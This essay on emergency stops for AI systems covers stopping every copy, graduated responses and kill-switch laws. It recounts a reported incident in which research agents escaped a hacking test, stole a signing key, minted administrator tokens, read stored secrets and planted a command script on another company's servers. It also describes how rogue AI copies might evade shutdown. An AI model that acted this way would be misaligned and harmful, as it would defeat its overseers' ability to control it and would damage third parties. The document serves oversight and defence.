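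The number of alerts also makes a single drastic response impractical. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* that the two companies were investigating that many incidents in September, most of which hadn't caused real-world harm. A company that could only shut everything down would have to do so constantly or ignore nearly all the incidents. But according to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop, so outsiders can't yet tell whether finer controls make its staff act sooner.

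Graduated levels are worth having if the operator decides in advance which events skip the milder ones. These events should include tampering with logs, interfering with the stop path and reaching a network that should be closed, because each suggests that the system can get around restrictions. When one occurs, software should disconnect the system immediately and leave the administrators to decide whether to go further.

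## Stopping every copy and confirming that it has stopped

Disconnecting a misbehaving AI system usually deals with one machine or one group of machines. A large service runs many copies of its model, and an agent may have left accounts, scheduled jobs and programs in places that nobody has thought to disconnect. A stop is complete when four conditions hold:

- No copy of the system is running.
- No credential that the system held or created still works.
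- No queued or scheduled action is waiting to take effect.
- Someone has confirmed all of this from evidence that the system couldn't have altered.

The operator has to define "the system", which could be one agent, all the agents in a test, or every version of a model. The weights can stay in storage, and a government order may require the operator to keep them. The definition does not include payments the bank has already made.

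Ending copies one at a time may not stop an AI system, because cluster software such as Kubernetes keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that end. If an engineer kills one of 40 copies, a new one will usually start within seconds. To stop them all, the engineer has to set the required number of copies to zero and make sure that no other program raises it again.

Credentials can multiply too. Many services accept any access token with a valid digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key can make new tokens faster than staff can revoke the old ones. Staff then have to replace the key, which also locks out every legitimate user until they get new tokens.

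### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives dates for most of the steps taken to stop a real AI system. A model built only for internal research did most of the damage. It ran as many separate agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents shared Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages, which they used as a message board.

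| Date (times in UTC) | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Took Artifactory offline after an outage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Resumed cyber evaluations with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Received an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
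| 20 July | Ended six groups of programs and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by agents; blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Had reports by this date that all work on the model's family had shut down; locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family |

The last entry was a saved version of a related model, not an exact copy, and it handled little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how the stop on 25 July relates to the shutdowns reported two days earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, stayed available to customers throughout.

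The delays had different causes. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory at 00:06 on 8 July, and the alert that led to the stop came eleven and a half days later. Investigating that alert and deciding what to do took another 5 hours and 34 minutes. Finding everything took about another ten days.

This count makes the company's response look better than it was, because its staff had received an alert on 27 June. A decision was the main reason for the 22-day delay that followed, during which the intrusion at Hugging Face took place, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it later set a deadline for unresolved alerts. But stopping that one run in June might not have been enough. After the July outage, the company revoked credentials and repaired Artifactory, then gave the same kind of tasks to agents that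 soon found another way out.

A faster decision on 19 July would have limited the damage inside OpenAI. In the hours between the alert and the halt, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which still existed more than seven hours after the halt began. One agent solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before staff began stopping the runs. A faster search for the last checkpoint wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion was over by the time of the search.

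Deleting accounts couldn't have been enough, because agents had stolen Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Artifactory had also issued access tokens on 9 July that were valid for a year. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment, which was drastic but easier to verify than a search for every token.

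The stolen secrets included sensor credentials from OpenAI's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that agents tampered with the sensors. But until staff replaced those credentials, a reading of no activity was weaker evidence that the agents had stopped than it would have been before the theft.

Some of the agents' work was running on other companies' machines. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. Ending the agents at OpenAI would have cut off the supply of new commands but left the script running, so Hugging Face had to clear its own servers. OpenAI also had to arrange the removal of files that agents had stored with another company.

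### Looking for copies that nobody listed

An operator who checks only the copies on its list can't discover that the list is incomplete. A better search starts from what any running copy needs. A server has to read the weights from storage before running the model, so the storage system's logs can show which machines loaded them. Network records show which machines answer requests, and power meters show which accelerators are busy. These last two searches can easily miss a rarely used checkpoint, because it answers few requests and uses little power.

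Two searches that use different evidence also give an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose that the job scheduler lists 40 running copies, the storage logs reveal 36, and 32 appear in both. The scheduler therefore found 32 of the 36 copies in the logs, or about 89%. If it found the same share of all copies, the total is:

40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45

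The two searches together found 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 different copies, so about one is probably still missing.

The method assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make a copy more likely to be missing from the other. A copy that an intruder has hidden may be missing from both, and the estimate will then be too low. Staff can therefore use the estimate as a reason to keep searching, but not as proof that they have found every copy.

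An operator can test the credentials more directly by trying the old tokens and checking that each service refuses them. It is harder to confirm that queued work has stopped, because other companies hold some of the queues. If one of those companies doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol, and the operator can't yet call the stop complete.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

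On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital knew where all its servers were but had no rule for disconnecting them. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same signal that had once switched that function on. An earlier change had also disconnected the old code from the counter that showed when an order was complete.

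When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already made. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

The staff tried to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This spread the fault by activating the old function on those servers as well.

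Companies often respond to faulty software by returning to an earlier version, and AI companies can do the same with an earlier checkpoint. But this changes what a system does without stopping it, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the system can do more harm than before. Disconnecting Knight's router would have worked whatever the cause. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, though Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

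According to the SEC, Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check works even if nobody understands the fault, because 212 incoming orders can't correctly produce millions of outgoing ones. An operator could also catch the looping harness by comparing the number of payments with the number of invoices.

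Knight also had a warning. Starting at about 8:01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, its staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them. OpenAI also had evidence of trouble before the worst damage, but its staff examined the evidence and made a judgement.

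### The NCSC's advice on emergency shutdown

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission, and plans to replace it with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including, where necessary, by restricting agents' access to the network and their communication with the servers that run the models. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes this capability as being able to "pull the plug" quickly.

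Cutting the link to the model is useful because the operator doesn't have to find every agent. If 500 harnesses depend on one inference service, the service can refuse requests from all 500 at once, including any missing from the operator's list. As with NVIDIA's Sentry, the harnesses and their tools keep running, so the operator also needs the network restrictions to block actions the agents have already chosen. The NCSC also recommends separating the agents from the inference service where possible, which makes the link easier to cut without disturbing either side.

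Other parts of the NCSC's advice help staff prepare for a stop. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, so staff can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. It also prefers credentials that expire quickly. If staff overlook a one-hour token, it stops working within the hour, whereas the year-long tokens in OpenAI's case could have outlasted the investigation. The NCSC counts sessions that are already logged in as part of the potential damage, because changing a password doesn't necessarily end them.

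Neither magazine mentions checking afterwards that the agents have stopped. An organisation could follow the advice as reported, cut every link it knows about and still have a copy running. The advice does call for activity logs and a named person responsible for the agents' operation, which would give the organisation a way to add that check.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), an earlier guide by the NCSC and its partners in four other countries, recommends considering simpler alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, such as dropping low-value tasks altogether. An organisation that deploys fewer agents has fewer to find in an emergency.

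### Copies beyond the operator's reach

An operator's switch controls only the operator's own machines and accounts. Cutting the link to one model may not stop a harness that can call another. Many developers set up a fallback model so that their service survives an outage, and the harness can't distinguish an outage from an emergency stop. The operator therefore has to turn off the fallback as part of the stop, or use network rules that let the harness reach only one inference service. If somebody else runs the harness, the operator can do neither. Each model provider can refuse its own service, but it may not know which provider the harness will try next.

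Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later remove the files from their own websites, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. A site that hosts models can block a known file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses copies that people have adapted to their own purposes.

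Thieves can create the same situation with weights that a company meant to keep private. Weights that take up 500 gigabytes fit on a portable drive, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy them in under seven minutes:

500 × 8 ÷ 10 = 400 seconds

OpenAI took over five hours to act on the alert of 19 July, so a thief could have finished stealing the weights long before such a response began. Afterwards, the company moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. This leaves fewer places from which someone could steal the weights, but it wouldn't affect a copy that someone had already taken.

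Anyone who has a copy of a model still needs hardware to run it. A large model needs several data-centre accelerators to run at a useful speed, and a thief who rents them can lose access if the cloud company finds out. Someone who owns the hardware can't be cut off this way, and many smaller published models run on an ordinary desktop computer. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed could stop both stolen and legitimate copies, but they exist only as designs.

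### RAND's last-resort options

If copies of a dangerous AI system had spread around the world, a government might want to stop all of them at once. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three ways the United States might attempt this alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which the system threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can function without people to maintain it. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

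**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes in space creates a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. One explosion produces a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land, the US would need:

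150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

A nuclear power trying to disable an AI with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would have to space the explosions out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while a system with shielded machines or backups might recover. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power would probably be better where the targets are known.

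**Internet shutdown.** Copies that can't communicate would find it harder to spread or coordinate. The paper considers three methods.

| Method | What the US would have to control | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send data | Nearly all of the largest network providers, most of them probably abroad | Set up routes through smaller networks |
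| Shut down the root servers that help turn website names into numeric addresses | Twelve operators, nine of them based in the US | Use stored records or the numeric addresses themselves |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred cables | Use private links and satellites |

Vermeer finds the root servers the most tractable target, though most address lookups might keep working for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible, but disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Shutting down the internet would also severely harm hospitals, banks and other services that rely on it. It would contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

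One proposed form of counter-AI software copies itself onto computers and uses up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue copies. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to defeat it, which could put it beyond human control too. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to compete for scattered machines. People would want a kill switch to remove the self-copying program after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find that switch and use it first.

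Vermeer considers none of the options likely to be reliable. The paper is a preliminary study, and some of the pessimism comes from its assumptions. An AI that needed large clusters of accelerators could run in far fewer places, and authorities could cut the power to each of them. The assumption that the US must act alone and immediately also rules out most forms of cooperation. Vermeer therefore recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis, so that many of them can act locally at the same time.

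## Who may order a stop, and how the switch can be misused

Vermeer advises governments and companies to plan to act together, but this advice leaves open who would have the right to order a stop. Ordering a stop is one of three separate powers. The other two are building the switch beforehand and deciding when the system may run again. A law can give each power to a different party.

| Who decides | Builds the switch | Uses it | Allows a restart | Main weakness |
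|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Loses revenue by stopping |
| Customer | Customer for the harness, developer for the model | Customer, for its own tasks | Customer | Can't stop the model for anyone else |
| State | Developer, under the state's rules | Developer, on the state's order | Whoever the law names, if it names anyone | Learns of trouble late and may abuse the power |

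The company that pays its suppliers through an agent is a customer in this sense. It can shut down its harness and revoke the bank token on its own, but it needs the model's provider to confirm that no more requests are arriving in its name. TechTarget advises companies to consider writing such powers to intervene into their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires it. A useful clause would name someone at the provider who can be reached at night and set a deadline for them to act.

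### The withdrawal of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Rep. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop them. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July.

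All three powers mattered in this case. Commerce decided on the stop, and its controls had to end before foreign users could return. But Anthropic had built the switch, which had no setting for nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have solved this, since a foreign national may live in Chicago and an American in Berlin. To tell them apart, the company would have to check every user's passport, which would clearly intrude on their privacy.

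The order was meant to exclude users abroad, and Americans lost access to the models as a side effect. A firm in Madrid that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have needed another model for almost three weeks because of a decision by a government in which it had no say.

The case also shows that the US government could already get a model withdrawn by using a law written to control exports. Congress's decision about a state switch is therefore whether to replace that improvised power with one that has defined triggers and a right of appeal.

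### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details are in their 13 July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill tracker's summary of H.R. 9917, gives the same financial thresholds, appeal deadlines and fines as the draft.

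The draft covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

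A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so under a literal reading of the revenue test, the act wouldn't cover it until January 2028. By then, its developer may have replaced it. On the same reading, the act wouldn't have covered either of the withdrawn Claude models, which were new in 2026. Homeland Security could close this gap by treating successive versions of a model as one technology.

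Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules that require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The draft doesn't define "shut down". A company could claim to have shut down a model that customers can no longer reach, even though copies still run in its own research clusters.

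Homeland Security must also consider requiring a graduated scale of measures, though it need not adopt one. It would begin with slowing the model, reducing its computing power or limiting users' access. Further measures include disabling one capability, suspending or shutting down the system, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must consider the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

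These provisions cover what a company must be able to do, and the draft leaves the engineering to the department's rules. It doesn't mention hardware switches, require a stop path independent of the AI system or set a maximum stop latency. A cancel command that passes through the harness might satisfy it. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but only after 180 days, three months after the binding rules are due.

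### Which incidents would allow an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft lists four kinds of incident, all of them outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
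- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last item is very broad. The draft gives examples such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. An agent that deletes a folder to free up space when its user only wanted a list of large files has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies must report covered incidents within 15 days of learning about them. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, so the department would need a narrower definition to keep the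 number of reports manageable.

The list may still miss both cases that prompted the bill's sponsors to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the draft defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the agents once they reached another company's servers. OpenAI's Sol model, which also took part in the breach, was on sale at the time.

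The Claude case fits the list less well, because the government acted on what the models could do, and the list covers only things that have already happened. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both cases, but under the draft, Commerce would probably have had to use export law again.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Under the draft, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Homeland Security must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, a site inspection or another forensic review. But the company has to act only "as soon as practicable", so carrying out an order could take minutes or days.

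The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A company that uses the full 48 hours may wait a week from the order for an answer from the official who gave it. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision.

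Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable if the system is dangerous, because automatically suspending the order would let any company delay a stop by appealing. But the draft doesn't specify when an order expires, who may lift it or what the company must prove before a restart. Perez found the same gap in other laws. Without an end date, a temporary stop could become permanent without any official deciding that it should.

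Violations of the act can cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the part on emergency orders up to $20 million. The department can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher fine would outweigh the income of a company near the revenue threshold, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. It is less impressive for a very large product:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

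A system that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more each day than the largest daily fine, though not all of that revenue is profit. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and for the largest developers a court order would probably be a bigger threat than the fine.

A clause that excuses violations caused by technical defects could weaken the whole scheme. The company only has to correct the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that receives an emergency order and finds that its switch doesn't work could therefore claim 30 days to repair it without having broken the law. If a company never tests its switch, it also never discovers the defect, so the 30 days don't begin.

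According to PRIA, the bill had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If that doesn't happen, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, although Lieu will then be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

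### Other attempts to legislate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the bill without a vote on its merits. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean more delay. On 15 September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had described three AI bills in Congress, none with a timetable for a vote.

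The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, focuses on overseeing developers. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it could therefore apply before an incident and to models still in development. WLRN also describes a planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would call for NIST to develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

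The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could perhaps still require a switch, but it would have trouble finding out whether the switch worked. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the full text hadn't appeared a week later.

In an order of September 2026, California Governor Newsom asked a panel to consider a kill switch but didn't require one. The UK government rejected an amendment on stopping AI systems that was proposed for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

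Of these lawmakers, only the EU has enacted a stop requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants, rather than by the size of the model. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. These people usually work for the customer using the system, and the article gives them no power over the same model elsewhere.

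Companies don't have to comply with the article yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

| Measure | Who has to build a switch | Who may order a stop | Status |
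|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers | The developer, or Homeland Security after an incident | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced models | The developer | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No specific duty reported | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July 2026; revised text awaited in late November |
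| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The customer's overseers | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| California order | Undecided | Undecided | Panel to consider the idea |

### The case against a state switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and considers misuse far more likely. He also expects companies to do just enough to satisfy the rules, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", and then stop competing to be safer.

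Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft bill is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. This timing counts against the suggestion in Reason's article that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Thierer's point about speed is much better. Homeland Security would often depend on the company's own report, due within 15 days. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A government order would be more useful against a company that refuses to stop or keeps selling a model already known to be dangerous.

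A government could try to abuse the draft's emergency powers by having individual users suspended, such as a newspaper or a political campaign that relies on the model, without shutting the model down. Under the draft, companies have to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the product's terms of service. Once the Secretary has declared a covered incident, an emergency order may include such suspensions. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary has to report it to Congress, but the report doesn't have to name the suspended users. The draft gives the right of appeal to the company, which might not risk a fight with its regulator over one customer.

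A state switch could also attract hackers. Anadolu Agency explains that under the bill, the company carries out each order and Homeland Security gets no direct access to its servers. An intruder in the department's network therefore couldn't stop an AI system directly. But the intruder could send a convincing fake order, and the engineer on duty would know that disobedience may cost $20 million a day. Companies and officials need to agree beforehand on how to authenticate an order, for example with a digital signature and a call to a known number. During the check, the company can apply a mild restriction that is easy to reverse.

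The hacking risk remains even if the state has no switch. Every company that can cut off its customers has a control that an intruder or a disgruntled employee would like to reach, and the same precautions apply to it.

### Customers who depend on the model

Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Few would under the AI Kill Switch Act, because hardly any medical software earns $500 million a year. But doctors could still lose access to the software if it runs on a covered model that is shut down. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses, whose work could stop because of an incident unrelated to them.

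A company's own decision to stop has the same effect on its customers, so this is more an argument for a backup than against the state. The customer can arrange for another provider's model to take over, but that conflicts with the previous requirement that a stop should cover every fallback. If the fault lies in one company's model, customers should switch to another, but if it lies in the agent, such as the harness that repeats payments, a new model just keeps the faulty agent running. Whoever orders a stop should therefore specify whether it applies to the model or the agent.

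Dependence also gives the holder of the switch bargaining power. A government that can cut off a model used in another country's hospitals and banks can extract concessions by threatening to do so. Foreign customers can protect themselves from this pressure by using a second provider under a different government, or by running published weights on their own machines. However, running published weights creates another copy that no emergency stop can reach.

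### The case against leaving it to the company

A company that sells access to a model pays for a stop in lost revenue and angry customers, while other people may suffer most of the harm from carrying on. The earlier rule, to stop when p × H > C, assumes that whoever decides cares about all of H. If the company bears only a share s of the harm, and considers only its own losses, it stops when

p × s × H > C

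Suppose a stop would cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion in harm if the system is misbehaving. Someone who counts the full harm would stop the system once the probability of misbehavior reached 1%. A company that expects to bear 5% of the harm would wait until the probability reached 20%.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence for both sides. Its staff let the test run of 27 June continue, but after the September incident the company paused its most capable models without a government order. Defenders of company control can also argue that only the developer can act within minutes and knows which servers to stop. However, both OpenAI cases concern research, and a company loses far more income in the short term by cutting off paying customers than by pausing research.

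Officials have the opposite bias. They don't pay for a needless stop, but voters will blame them for a disaster they could have prevented. If an official counted only a tenth of the $10 million cost, they would stop the system once the probability of disaster reached 0.1%. An official close to the industry, or worried about competition with China, might be too reluctant to stop it. If either party decided alone, its bias would distort the decision.

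Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, also makes a commercial argument for the bill. He says in Lieu's announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win more customers. That may be true if the developer controls the switch, but one that a government can use for its own purposes might drive customers away, especially abroad. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, but that figure doesn't show whom voters would trust to use it.

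### Dividing the authority

Either the company or the state should be able to order a stop, but a restart should require more agreement, much like Guillotine's voting rules for a single machine. The company would act within minutes on its own evidence. The state would order the stop if the company refused, and an independent assessor would test the repair before customers got the model back.

This arrangement gives the state a new way to abuse its power, because it could keep a safe model off the market by withholding approval. An expiry date on stop orders limits this danger. In US courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but the order lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it. A stop order could likewise end after 14 days unless the government convinced a judge to extend it. The judge would have to decide a technical dispute quickly,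 but the government would at least have to produce its evidence.

Logs make abuse easier to prove later, though they don't prevent it. Each entry should record who asked for the stop, on what evidence, what the company did and when it confirmed the result. The log should also record refusals, because the mistake of 27 June was a decision to let a run continue. Neither the company nor the department should be able to alter the log, so a court or another outside body should hold a copy.

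Drills would answer part of Thierer's complaint about a false baseline if the law judged companies on measured stop latency rather than on whether they own a switch. An assessor could choose a small share of a company's servers, send a test order without warning the staff on duty, and measure the time until an outside check confirms the stop. Some test orders should be forgeries, so that staff practise rejecting them. Mandatory drills would also fix the 30-day clause, because a company could no longer avoid discovering a defect by not looking for one.

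The FRONTIER Act already proposes that the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and those organisations could also run the drills. They would need protection from pressure by both the company and the department, because an assessor paid by the company may go easy on it, and one that depends on the department for a licence may hesitate to report an improper order. Publishing the drill results would help. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests, which makes sense for a switch's design but not for how long it took to work.

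Users abroad would still have little influence. An American court can restrain the American government, but a hospital in Lyon probably couldn't get a case heard in time to help. The US could promise allied governments notice of an order and a temporary exception for essential services, but a foreign hospital would be wise to keep a backup in case the US breaks that promise.
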